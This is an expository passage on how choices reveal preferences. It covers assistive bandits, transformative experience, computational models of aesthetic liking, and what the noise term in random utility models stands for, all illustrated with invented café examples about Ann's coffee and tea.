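In these models, the diner finds out what she craves without eating anything, whereas in *preference discovery* a person learns how much she likes an option only by trying it. The usual model is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and learns about each one only by playing it. While trying an unfamiliar machine, the gambler can't play the best one found so far.

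Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, add a robot assistant to the bandit problem. In each round the person asks for an option and the robot decides which option she gets. Only she observes how much she likes it, so the robot has to infer her tastes from her requests.

If she already knows her tastes and makes only random errors, the robot can do well by always giving her whatever she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total loss from its mistakes then stays finite on average, however long it runs. But they also prove that the same robot can fail permanently with someone who is still learning her tastes.

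An invented example shows how this can happen even without a robot. Ann knows that she enjoys coffee half the time. She would enjoy a new tea 70% of the time, but she doesn't know that. She starts with tea and keeps ordering it as long as she has enjoyed at least half the cups. Otherwise she goes back to coffee for good. About 43% of people following this rule will eventually give up the tea, usually after one or two bad cups at the start. An analyst who fits a Bradley-Terry model to their orders after that will conclude that they strongly prefer coffee, although they would enjoy the tea more. More of the same data won't correct the mistake, because they never try the tea again.

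Chan and colleagues show that a robot can prevent this by making the person try every option from time to time, but less and less often. If she most often requests the option that has pleased her most on average so far, the share of rounds in which she gets a worse option shrinks towards zero.

A person can also choose badly on her own and yet be easy to help. Suppose Ann repeats her last order if it pleased her and switches if it didn't. With the same figures, she would drink tea on 62.5% of mornings and coffee on the rest, and would never settle on the better drink. A Bradley-Terry model with a utility difference of about 0.5 reproduces that rate, but it treats her switches as noise, even though each one shows that the last cup disappointed her. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot assisting someone who follows this rule can do as well as if it observed her enjoyment directly.

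Their results come from proofs and simulations rather than experiments with people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises this line of work for relying on strong assumptions about how the person learns and for aiming only to assist her. It uses weaker assumptions and tries to infer what she likes.

### Whether an untried taste can have a value

In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) argues that for some experiences, a person has no value to put into such a calculation until she has had them. Paul imagines someone in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never tasted, for breakfast. Some people call durian the king of fruits and others find it repulsive. Paul holds that she can't know what durian tastes like until she tries it, so the utility of eating it is, in a sense, not defined for her. She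 therefore can't choose between the fruits by which taste she prefers.

*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* separates the argument into two premises. One is that you can know what an experience is like only if you have had it. The other is that you can estimate its value to you, even approximately, only if you know what it is like.

Several critics reject the first premise, at least for ordinary tastes. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a new experience usually resembles familiar ones closely enough to give partial knowledge of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports a similar point from Zimmerman and Ullman, that a person who has eaten green and red grapes can make an informed guess about a yellow one. Paul replies that if someone knows enough beforehand, the experience isn't transformative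 for her. That seems right for the grape, but the argument then applies to fewer tastes.

The second premise looks weaker. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience that nobody can describe. It would be reasonable to look inside. Paul replies that someone who looks for this reason isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. This is true, but an expected-utility calculation only requires the value of the experience.

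Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how to do the calculation. The traveller treats her own utility function as uncertain. She lists the utility functions she might have and gives each a probability, much as Kreps's diner does with her cravings. Suppose, for illustration, that pineapple has a utility of 4 for her, and that there is a 30% chance she will love durian (utility 10) and a 70% chance she will dislike it (utility −2). The expected utility of durian is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6, which is less than 4, so for a single breakfast she should have pineapple.

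If she is staying for ten breakfasts, she should try the durian. Ten pineapples are worth 40. If she tries durian on the first morning and then sticks with whichever fruit she prefers, she has a 30% chance of a total of 100 and a 70% chance of −2 + 9 × 4 = 34, for an average of 53.8.

Pettigrew suggests basing the probabilities on other people's reports. If 70% of surveyed people who resemble the agent loved an experience, she can start with a 70% chance that she will too. She should discard that figure if she learns that their other tastes are very different from hers. A related problem, raised by the philosopher Sarah Moss, is that a person may not know whether she belongs to a group with different odds. Both points matter more where much of taste is private, as with abstract paintings, and less where people largely agree. For durian, the traveller would do better to ask people who share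 her other likes and dislikes, which is roughly how Higashi's model predicted ratings of new pictures from a few old ones.

Paul objects that relying on strangers' reports makes a decision inauthentic, because the person isn't valuing the outcome from her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the person is using the reports to learn about herself, not obeying the majority. Paul is happy for the traveller to toss a coin or try durian out of curiosity, since little is at stake. Paul is mainly concerned with decisions such as having a first child. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) argues that it isn't rational to base that choice on imagining what parenthood would be like.

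### Discovering a taste and changing it

Parenthood also raises a different problem, because it may change what a person wants. In the chapter *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires and love it. Their reports are good evidence that she would be glad afterwards, but they now have vampires' preferences, which she does not yet share.

If the traveller discovers that she likes durian, her earlier reluctance was based on a poor guess about her own taste, and she has every reason to accept the correction. A changed taste doesn't correct anything. Suppose Ann takes sugar in her coffee and knows that after a month without it she would come to like coffee black. She now values a future of sweet coffee at 5 and a future of black coffee at 2. After the month, she would value black coffee at 6. If she keeps taking sugar, she will go on valuing sweet coffee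 at 5. (These figures are also invented.)

Pettigrew handles such cases by weighting the agent's utility function at each time and adding up the weighted utilities. If her present taste has weight w and her later taste has weight 1 − w, keeping the sugar is worth 5 and giving it up is worth 2w + 6(1 − w). Giving it up is better only if w is below 0.25.

Pettigrew doesn't claim to know the right weights. Giving less weight to future tastes that differ from present ones lets a left-wing voter ignore the views of a possible right-wing future self. But it would also lead people to turn down changes, such as becoming a parent, just because they haven't happened yet. The sum also assumes that a utility of 6 next month means as much as a utility of 6 today, although each utility function has its own arbitrary unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several proposals for matching the units and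 leaves open whether they succeed. It also reports Paul's complaint that Pettigrew's method treats a future self like another person whose interests must be balanced against one's own.

Kreps assumes that the diner endorses whatever taste she turns out to have, so the issue doesn't arise in his model. This assumption doesn't hold for the man who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him. He prefers a menu without wine, which violates the condition that adding options never makes a menu worse. Dekel and colleagues drop this condition in their more general model, so satisfying some future tastes can count against a menu.

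It is hard to tell from an agent's choices alone whether she is discovering a taste or changing it. Whether Ann is finding out that she likes black coffee or coming to like it, she will order it more and more often. A noise term drawn each morning from the same distribution would miss this trend in both cases. Her enjoyment of each cup is more informative. If she is discovering a fixed taste, her tenth cup should, on average, please her about as much as her first did, and only her expectations should change. If her taste is changing, her enjoyment should rise.

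*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) notes that researchers had proposed many formulas for how liking depends on past exposure, but had little evidence about whether tastes change over short periods. Its experiment therefore has people read comics and report how much they like them, instead of inferring enjoyment from their choices.

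## Modelling where a liking comes from

If Ann comes to like black coffee after a month of drinking it, an analyst can record the change by giving black coffee a higher utility. That does not explain why her taste changed or predict what she will come to like next. Some psychologists and computer scientists have built models that calculate how much a person will like something from what they have already seen, heard or tasted. If such a model is right, Ann's history predicts part of what looks like noise in her choices.

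### Liking as easy processing plus learning

Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, start from the idea that the brain tries to predict what it will see and hear. People enjoy a sight or sound if it is easy to process now, or if it makes the things they expect to meet later easier to process. In the simplest form of the model, the value of a stimulus at time t is

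A(t) = r(t) + ΔV(t)

The first term, r(t), measures *fluency*, the ease with which the person processes the stimulus. Her brain keeps a running summary of what it has met, with an average and a spread for each feature, such as the tempo of a song. Brielmann and Dayan call this summary the system state, X(t), and define fluency as the log of the stimulus's probability under it:

r(t) = log p(s(t) | X(t))

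If the distribution is bell-shaped, r(t) is a constant minus half the squared distance between the stimulus and the average, measured in standard deviations, so stimuli near the average score high.

The second term measures learning. V is the average fluency she can expect from future stimuli:

V = K − KL(pT ‖ pX)

Here K is a constant, pT is the distribution of stimuli she expects to meet over the long run, and pX is the distribution that her current state predicts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly pX approximates pT. ΔV(t) is the change in V that results from meeting the stimulus, because each encounter moves her average part of the way towards what she has just met:

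new average = old average + α × (stimulus − old average)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1.

### Three songs in a new city

Suppose Ann has moved to a city where she expects to hear a style of music she hardly knows. All the figures here are invented. Songs lie on a single scale, with the music she knows centred on 0 and the local style centred on 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Her learning rate is 0.5. The constants don't affect comparisons between songs, so we set them to zero.

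A song at position 2 has a fluency of −2²/2 = −2. Hearing it moves her average from 0 to 1, which raises V from −6²/2 = −18 to −5²/2 = −12.5. The learning term is therefore 5.5, and the song's value is 3.5.

| Song | Position | Fluency | Learning | Value at first | Value after four plays of the moderately new song |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6.06 |
| Moderately new | 2 | −2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
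| Very strange | 5 | −12.5 | 11.875 | −0.625 | 0.34 |

At first, Ann likes the moderately new song best. She would learn more from the strange song, but she finds it too hard to follow. After four plays of the moderately new song, her average is 1.875. By then she has little left to learn from that song, and the strange one has become easier, so she narrowly prefers the strange one.

Ann's old favourite drops to last place because playing it would move her average back away from the local style. This drop seems exaggerated, because the simple model gives her one average for all music, whereas a real listener can presumably learn a new style without unlearning the old one.

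If Ann had played the strange song from the start, its value over the first four plays would have been −0.63, 0.47, 0.43 and 0.26. These values follow the pattern of the *mere-exposure effect*, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968. People tend to like something more as they encounter it more often, up to a point, and then get bored. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports a similar rise and fall in how people listen to newly released songs, although replaying a song is only an indirect sign of enjoying it.

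The example contains no random draws. An analyst who gave each song a fixed utility would have to assign all these changes to the noise term, and would then expect them in no particular order.

### How well the model fits people's ratings

Brielmann and Dayan fitted a simple version of the model to beauty ratings that Tinio and Leder published in 2009. The participants had repeatedly seen simple or complex patterns, some of them symmetric. The model reproduced the average ratings, but matching a few averages is not a demanding test. Other theories account for some of the same results. *A Fisher Information Theory of Aesthetic Preference for Complexity*, for example, explains why people often like medium complexity best by supposing that they like stimuli that show them how much information to expect from their surroundings.

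In a later experiment, Brielmann, Dayan and their student Max Berentelg tested the model on individuals by having 59 people rate 55 computer-blended images of dogs. The model's values had a median correlation of 0.65 with a person's ratings. The group's average ratings had a median correlation of only 0.01 with a person's ratings, so people evidently shared almost no taste in these dogs.

The comparison favours the model, because the model can adapt to each person and a group average can't. A fairer comparison would be with a fixed utility function that has personal weights on the same image features. The order of the images provides stronger evidence. *Developing a comprehensive model of aesthetic choice* (2023), a final report to the German Research Foundation (DFG), reports that the model predicted ratings best when it received the images in the order the person had seen them. It captured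 17% more variance on average than with random orders. A fixed utility function gives the same predictions in any order, so it can't capture this effect. The effect need not come from learning, since someone who judged each dog against the one before would also produce an order effect.

Presentation order may matter less when the options differ widely. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that it affected repeated beauty ratings when the stimuli were similar, but not when they were diverse. Ratings also varied more from one occasion to the next when the set of stimuli was larger. The paper suggests that people spread their attention more thinly over a larger set, but notes that Brielmann and Dayan's learning process might explain both results.

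The model can represent private taste by giving each person her own system state and expectations. The analyst has to infer these from her ratings, since nobody has a record of every dog she has ever seen. The model therefore explains how a taste changes better than it explains how the taste began. Starr (2023), in *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, points out that Brielmann and Dayan designed the model for pleasures of the senses, so it doesn't cover enjoyment of a plot or a character.

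### Beauty as compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, had earlier proposed a related theory. He imagines an observer who stores everything it perceives and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Among comparable things, the most beautiful is the one the observer can describe in the fewest bits. Interest is the rate at which beauty grows:

I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

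D is the thing observed, O(t) is the state of the observer at time t, and B is the beauty of D to that observer. Suppose a song takes 1,000 bits to encode at first, then 900, 850 and 845 as the listener learns its patterns (invented figures). Its interest is the drop at each step, which is 100 bits, then 50, then 5. The song is most beautiful at the last play, when it takes the fewest bits to encode, but by then it has nearly stopped being interesting.

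This explains why a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring. The observer can already compress the dark room almost completely and will never learn to compress the noise. A theory that equated interest with surprise would wrongly predict that the noise is fascinating.

Schmidhuber keeps beauty and interest apart, and his agent seeks only interest. Brielmann and Dayan add fluency and learning together, so a person can still enjoy a song when they have nothing left to learn from it, which fits the way people replay their favourites. Schmidhuber also rewards any learning that further compresses the observer's stored experience, while Brielmann and Dayan reward only learning that helps with what the person expects to meet. If Ann learned that she was about to move to the new city, their model would change her ranking of the three songs before she had heard any more music. Schmidhuber's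 would not, unless the news itself helped her compress what she had already heard. Researchers could test this by telling listeners which style they will hear next week.

Schmidhuber's theory allows for individual taste because people with different experiences compress things differently. He suggests that many people prefer faces like their own because they see themselves in the mirror every day, but he offers no experimental evidence. He excludes pleasures that come from other rewards, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss, so the theory leaves out much of what people like in food and in each other.

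### Recent tests of fluency and learning

López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, tested the fluency idea on faces. They trained twelve neural networks to compress and reconstruct pictures of faces, without using attractiveness ratings. They then measured how compactly and accurately each network encoded 597 new faces. People tended to rate the better-encoded faces as more attractive, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.31 depending on the training pictures. Fluency in this sense accounts for 6% to 10% of the variance in average attractiveness.

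Faces closer to the average of their ethnic and gender group were also more attractive, as both fluency theories predict. But people's social and emotional impressions of a face predicted its attractiveness much better (0.70) than they predicted the networks' measure of fluency (0.26). Compressing pictures doesn't seem to capture much of these impressions.

Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025), in *Less is more*, used 4,914 photographs of objects and scenes, which 1,118 people had rated for enjoyment. They counted the units each picture activated in a network trained to recognise objects, as a stand-in for the energy the brain would use to process it. People slightly preferred pictures that activated fewer units (the rank correlation between activity and liking was −0.16). When they gave each layer of the network its own weight, activity explained 13.3% of the variance in average liking.

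The trained network's predictions correlated with liking at 0.37, but untrained networks with random connections reached between 0.15 and 0.29, so some of that predictive power did not come from experience. In brain scans of four people, the strongest correlation between activity in a visual region and liking was only −0.10. Tang and colleagues deliberately set boredom aside, so their measure doesn't explain why people don't admire blank white rooms.

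Both studies used ratings averaged over many people, so neither tests private taste. López and Triesch's method could test it if someone trained a separate network for each person on the faces that person sees every day.

Vessel, Frankel and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a Learning Theory of Aesthetic Appeal*, came closer by giving people new experience. They trained 24 participants to tell Henri Martin's paintings from Alfred Sisley's. On another day, the participants rated 80 paintings by the two artists for familiarity, uniqueness and appeal. Appeal rose with uniqueness (correlation 0.33) and slightly with familiarity (0.15). This fits the idea that people like things at the edge of what they know.

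The training also changed which paintings seemed familiar or unique. But Vessel and colleagues don't report whether it changed which paintings people liked, and that is the main evidence a learning theory needs. People may simply call a painting unique when they like it.

### Predicting liking from visible features

A less ambitious approach is to ask which features of a picture people respond to. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, had seven people each rate 1,001 paintings on a four-point scale, and 1,359 people online rate about 60 each. They described every painting by 13 features. Nine came mostly from image processing, such as brightness contrast, blur and the size of the largest segment. Thirteen people with experience of art judged the other four: whether the painting was abstract or concrete, dynamic or still, hot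 or cold, and positive or negative in mood. The predicted liking is a weighted sum:

liking = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + … + w13 × feature 13

As in Higashi's model, each person can have her own weights. Starr gives the model's accuracy as a correlation of 0.46 or 0.44, so it explains about a fifth of the variance. Weights learned from one group also predicted other people's ratings. But Starr notes that other viewers' average ratings predicted liking better than the 13 features did, so the features miss some of what people agree on.

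Iigaya and colleagues found that people differed in their weights and in how well other people's weights predicted their ratings. Personal weights can therefore capture some private taste. But nobody in the study rated a painting twice, so the unexplained variance could be private taste or noise.

In a follow-up study, *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) scanned six people while each rated 1,000 paintings over four days. The weighted sum again predicted their ratings, and a neural network built to recognise objects and retrained on average ratings of art predicted them about as accurately. The network's activity tracked many of the 13 features even though it had not been trained on them. Features such as concreteness were clearest in its later layers, and the brain's visual areas showed a similar progression.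 Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, rose with liking in all six people.

These results make it plausible that the brain builds a liking out of features, but a good match between two sets of numbers doesn't show how the brain does it. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026) makes this point about networks that resemble the visual system. Even if a model predicts ratings better, we need separate evidence that it describes how a liking forms.

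Because the weighted sum is a utility function over properties, it can score paintings that a person has never seen. But it takes her weights as given, so it doesn't explain why she likes abstract art or predict that she will tire of it. It also can't represent a preference for a medium amount of something, such as two sugars rather than none or five, unless the analyst adds a feature for distance from the ideal amount.

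Researchers have since applied the approach to films. In *Visual features predict continuous aesthetic preferences in naturalistic and artistic movies*, people moved a slider to show how appealing they found each moment of *Home*, a nature documentary, or *Loving Vincent*, an animation in the style of Van Gogh. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* reports that a model trained on the group's average could predict the ratings of someone left out of the training data. Its predictions were more accurate for the documentary, which fits the finding in *On the Role of Individual Differences* (2025) that judgments of artworks are more individual than judgments of photographs.

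Iigaya and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work for other kinds of object. It might, but the weights differ between categories. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* found that, in laboratory ratings, hue raised liking for abstract fractal patterns and lowered it for snacks, while sharpness raised liking for both. A model of flavour also needs its own features. Iigaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's liking for foods depended on ingredients such as sugar and fat.

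### Tastes learned from rewards

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from rewards, offers a way to explain where the weights come from. *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values* applies it to aesthetic taste and emphasises personal experience and culture. In the standard rule, a person predicts how rewarding something will be from its features, and then corrects her weights:

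new weight = old weight + α × (reward − predicted reward) × feature

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ann starts out indifferent to bitterness and each cup of coffee gives her a reward of 1 because it wakes her up. With a learning rate of 0.2, her weight on bitterness is 0.20 after one cup, 0.36 after two, 0.49 after three and 0.89 after ten. Ben also starts out indifferent but drinks only decaf, so he gets no reward and stays indifferent.

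Different experiences can therefore give two people different private tastes. Starr cites a study of identical twins in which people's departures from average judgments of faces were due more to environment than to genes. This supports the idea that people acquire private taste, but it does not show that they acquire it through rewards, since exposure is also part of a person's environment.

The café could distinguish between the two explanations by secretly switching Ann to a decaf that tastes the same. If she likes bitterness because of the reward, her liking should fade over the following weeks. If she likes it because it has become easy to process, the switch should make no difference. A fixed utility function with a noise term also predicts no lasting change.

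Reward learning can also explain the cases that Schmidhuber leaves out. A song can become dear to someone because she heard it during her first kiss, and a person can become attractive because time with him has been enjoyable. But reward learning can't explain attraction on a first meeting unless the new person resembles someone familiar. It also has to take some rewards as given. Ann likes bitterness because she likes being awake, but the model doesn't explain why she likes being awake.

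Exposure and reward can shape a liking together. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) gives separate rules for mere exposure, for conditioning by pleasant or unpleasant surprises, and for getting used to things. It represents tastes and options as points in a space of features. The paper proves that under these rules a person's taste stays within the region spanned by her starting taste, the available options and their opposites, so the tastes she can develop depend on the options she is offered.

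### Whether a preference needs an inference

In 1980 Zajonc drew a bolder conclusion from the exposure effect, arguing that "preferences need no inferences". He meant that a feeling of liking can come before any deliberate thought, or without it. In one experiment behind this claim, people saw shapes so briefly that they couldn't later tell them from new ones, yet they tended to prefer the shapes they had seen.

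Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors reply in the chapter *Preferences Need Inferences*, which defends predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors. On this theory, even seeing a shape involves inferring what caused the light that reached the eye. A shape may be easier to infer if the viewer has seen it before, whether or not she recognises it.

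The two sides partly mean different things by "inference". Zajonc denies that liking depends on conscious thought, and his opponents hold that it depends on unconscious perception. Both could be right, and either way the liking remains a non-rational preference. Ann's brain processing a shape quickly may cause her to like it, but it isn't her reason for liking it.

Disagreement remains about desire. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that predictive processing has no conventional concept of rewards, goals or values, and drops the sharp division between beliefs and desires. This is hard to apply to flavour. Bread tastes better to a hungry person than to someone who has just eaten, even if it is equally familiar to both. A defender of the theory can say that the body predicts being fed, so hunger is a kind of prediction error. But a prediction that persists however often it fails looks very much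 like a desire.

According to *the sensory valuation account of aesthetic experience*, the senses pass information to a reward system, and the resulting liking also depends on what the person has learned, the state of her body and what she is doing. If that is right, an analyst predicting how much Ann will enjoy a slice of bread should find out when she last ate.

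## Deciding what the noise term stands for

Ann might eat a slice of bread one morning and leave it the next because she is less hungry. An analyst who doesn't know when she last ate will put the difference in hunger into the noise term. But she might instead have failed to notice the bread on the second morning, or reached for it and picked up a roll by accident. The same formula for choice rates can fit all three cases, even though what she would have enjoyed differs between them.

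### Six reasons why a choice can vary

Strzalecki's textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025) covers six reasons why choices vary. Any of them could produce the invented café record of 73 coffees and 27 teas.

The simplest interpretation of the noise term is that people differ. If the record comes from 100 café customers who each visited once, perhaps 73 always want coffee and 27 always want tea, and nobody chooses at random. *Stochastic Choice* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016) gives this as one of two interpretations of random choice, in which the analyst sees only how choices are distributed in a population. If the café added a button that repeated a customer's previous order, it would be right for every returning customer. If each customer instead had a fresh 73% chance of wanting coffee every morning, the button would be right only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

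One person's tastes can also change from day to day. A woman who usually wants coffee may want tea when she has a cold. She might not have been able to predict her order the night before, but she knows what she wants when she reaches the counter, so by then her order is random only to the analyst.

Her information can change while her tastes stay the same. Suppose she prefers fresh coffee to tea and tea to stale coffee, and on some mornings she can smell that the pot has been standing for hours. An analyst who had smelled the same pot could predict her order.

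Attention works similarly. If the teas are listed on a board that she sees only when the queue is short, she will order coffee on busy mornings without considering tea. Her order is again random only to someone who doesn't know what she noticed. Unlike the woman with a cold, she might change her order if somebody pointed out the board.

Slips are different because she means to press "coffee" but presses "tea". She can't predict these orders any better than the analyst can. She may also randomise on purpose, for example by tossing a coin because she likes some variety and doesn't care which mornings she gets it. Someone who knew everything about her tastes could still give only the odds of each order. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, cite experiments which indicate that people sometimes randomise deliberately.

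### The same choice rates from different agents

In the random-utility story behind the Bradley-Terry model, each drink's value gets an independent Gumbel shock. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an agent who makes the same choices with no shocks at all. Her utilities are fixed, and she chooses the odds of picking each option so as to maximise

Σ [u(z) × p(z) − c(p(z))]

The sum runs over the options z on the menu, p(z) is the probability of picking z, and c is a cost that depends on that probability. Take c(p) = p log p, using natural logarithms. This is negative for any probability between 0 and 1, so it works as a bonus for mixing. If coffee has a utility of 1 and tea has a utility of 0, the totals are:

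| Chance of coffee | Total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 |
| 73% | 1.31 |
| 90% | 1.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The best odds are 73%, exactly what the Gumbel shocks give for the same two utilities.

The bonus might represent a real liking for variety. It might also come from the effort of choosing carefully, since someone who finds it tiring to avoid mistakes will accept a few. Fudenberg and colleagues show that it can also come from uncertainty about one's own utility. A diner who doesn't know which of two dishes she will like may mix them as a hedge, as if an opponent were going to pick her true tastes to make her choice turn out badly.

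*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) proves a broader equivalence. In a *rational inattention* model, the agent doesn't know how good each option is today and has to spend effort to find out. The paper shows that a generalised version of this model and the model of fixed utility plus noise produce the same choice probabilities, but the systematic utilities no longer mean the same thing. In the simplest case, with a noise scale of 1, they are related by

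fitted utility of x = today's payoff from x + log(overall rate of choosing x)

Suppose Ann orders coffee on 73% of mornings overall, and an analyst looks only at mornings when the coffee and the tea were equally good. If she still orders coffee on 73% of those mornings, the fitted utilities will differ by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The analyst might conclude that she enjoyed the coffee more on those mornings, when she was choosing it because it is usually better.

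In the extreme case, she never picks an option, and the matching noise model has to give it a utility of minus infinity. She may simply have decided that the option wasn't worth investigating, but that utility looks like intense loathing.

Random attention can also look like random taste. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a model by Manzini and Mariotti in which people consider only a random part of each menu, and note that its main version is a special case of random utility. This is because overlooking the tea affects what someone orders in the same way as temporarily finding it worthless.

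Fudenberg and colleagues' agents can make some choices that no random utility model allows, and vice versa, so experiments with several menus can sometimes distinguish the two families of models. The logit belongs to both, so a good logit fit doesn't help in deciding between them.

### How much structure the noise term can hold

A random utility model draws a whole utility function each time the person chooses. With finitely many options, this is no more general than adding noise to a fixed utility, as long as the noise may have any distribution.

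To prove this, the modeller can replace each utility function with ranks that count up from the least liked option, since only the order of the options affects a choice. Using ranks keeps the averages finite. Let v(x) be x's average rank over all the draws, and let e(x) be x's rank in a particular draw minus that average. Then v(x) + e(x) is x's rank in that draw, so every choice stays the same.

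Suppose Ann is in a coffee mood on half of all mornings and a tea mood on the other half. (These figures are invented too.)

| Drink | Value in coffee mood | Value in tea mood | v | e in coffee mood | e in tea mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Green tea | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Black tea | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The noise here is just her mood. The modeller could even set v to zero for every drink and put the values into e without changing the predictions. Adding a noise term therefore assumes very little by itself, except that the distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the menu.

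The next assumption, that the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, is usually the strong one. In Ann's case both parts are false. The two teas always rise and fall together, and coffee varies twice as much as either. If a modeller kept the sizes in the table but drew each drink's noise independently, green tea would be down and black tea up on a quarter of mornings. Both would then be worth 2, and if the modelled Ann broke ties with a coin toss, she would choose black tea over green 12.5% of the time, which the real Ann never does.

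Independence makes more sense when many small, unrelated things affect each option, such as how fresh each cake looks in the display case. It is also harmless if the analyst only wants to predict choices between one pair of drinks, because some difference in systematic utility will reproduce any choice rate between 0 and 100%.

Modellers often also assume that the noise is independent from one occasion to the next. This assumption fails when, for example, a week-long cold makes someone favour tea, because five teas in a row are then much more likely than if the draws were independent.

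### What it is worth to have tea on the menu

The utilities are still 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and the Gumbel shocks still have a scale of 1 and a mean of zero. Ann's usual café sells only coffee, which is worth 1 to her on average. The owner is thinking of adding tea, which Ann would order on 27% of mornings.

If the shocks are real changes in taste, she gets whichever drink she would enjoy more that morning. For Gumbel shocks, the average value of the better drink has a simple formula:

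log(exp(1) + exp(0)) = log(3.718) ≈ 1.31

On mornings when she orders tea, her enjoyment averages 1.31, while coffee would have given her only about 0.15. Adding tea therefore raises her average enjoyment from 1 to 1.31.

If the shocks are errors, each drink is worth only its systematic utility to her, whatever she thought when she ordered. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) uses this interpretation, in which people measure their own utility with an error and maximise the mismeasured version. Ann's average is then

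0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73

so adding tea makes her worse off. If one unit of utility is worth a dollar to her, having tea on the menu for 100 mornings either benefits her by about $31 or costs her about $27, and her orders are the same either way.

The effort interpretation gives a third answer. Subtracting 0.69 from each total in the table of odds sets the effort of a coin toss to zero without changing which odds are best. The total at 73% is then 0.62, which is 0.73 from the drinks minus 0.11 for the effort of choosing. With only coffee on the menu, she has nothing to decide and gets 1.

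Fudenberg and colleagues point out that random utility implies an extra option never makes anyone worse off, which they find counterintuitive in some situations. Under their approach, an extra option can make someone worse off but doesn't have to. As with Kreps's diner, what Ann would pay to keep the tea is better evidence of its value to her than her orders are.

The shocks may well be real tastes on some mornings and errors on the rest. If so, she would gain from the tea as long as they were real tastes on at least 46% of mornings.

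Suppose a formal agent orders for Ann and can't observe her cravings. Always ordering coffee gives her an average utility of 1, whether her variation reflects taste or error. Copying her choice rates by ordering tea on a random 27% of mornings would give her only 0.73, even if her variation reflects real tastes, because the tea mornings wouldn't coincide with her cravings. The agent should therefore imitate her variety only if it counts variety as good for her in itself. If her cravings are real and she is willing to answer, it should ask her what she wants.

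### Partial errors, overlooked options and biased errors

Sometimes only part of what drives a choice matters to the person's welfare. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism* describes Goldin and Reck's (2022) model of choices with a default option. People act as if choosing any other option made them worse off. Some fraction of that loss is real, such as the bother of switching, and the rest is a mistake.

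Suppose the café's app selects coffee unless Ann changes it. One morning she would enjoy tea more by 0.5, but she acts as if the hassle of switching would take away 0.8, so she keeps the coffee. If only a quarter of that hassle is real, switching would have taken away 0.2, and she lost 0.3 by keeping the coffee. If three quarters is real, switching would have taken away 0.6, more than she would gain from tea, and she was right to keep the coffee. The app records the same choice in both cases.

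Mistaking inattention for taste can also distort estimates of who loses from a price rise. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) gives a choice formula that fits both a population whose preferences vary and one whose attention varies. The paper finds that these two explanations imply very different distributions of *equivalent variation*, the amount of money that would affect a person's welfare as much as a price change does.

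Suppose a café raises the price of coffee from $3 to $4, and 20 of its 100 regular customers stop buying. If all 20 were paying attention, they must have valued the coffee at between $3 and $4, so each loses at most a dollar. But they may have stopped noticing the coffee because the café had listed it on a board of bargains at $3 and no longer does. If they value a coffee at $6, each loses the $3 of benefit they used to get, and their total loss is $60 instead of at most $20. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* concludes that it will be difficult to tell from choice data alone which explanation is right.

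Even the ranking of the drinks is uncertain if Ann's errors might not average zero. Suppose she enjoys tea more than coffee by 1, but an advertisement makes her overestimate coffee by 2 every morning. She then chooses as if coffee were better by 1, so with the usual Gumbel noise she still picks it 73% of the time. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism* points out that treating a random utility model as a model of errors doesn't, by itself, restrict how well off people are. Ann's welfare of 0.73 therefore depends on assuming that her errors don't favour either drink on average. If the noise were real taste shocks, a constant boost to coffee would be part of how much she likes it.

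### When the interpretation makes little difference

An analyst who only wants to predict choices in a fixed setting can mostly ignore whether the noise term stands for taste shocks or errors. If both have the same distribution and the model draws them afresh each time, the two interpretations give every possible record of choices the same probability, so more data from the same café wouldn't favour either one. Under both interpretations, an owner deciding how much tea to buy for the next 100 mornings should expect about 27 orders, give or take four or five.

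A structured model may not improve that forecast either. Knowing that Ann drinks tea when she has a cold helps only if the owner will know about the cold before buying the tea. Otherwise the owner has to average over mornings with and without a cold, which the noise term already does. The simpler model also has fewer numbers to estimate, which helps when the record is short.

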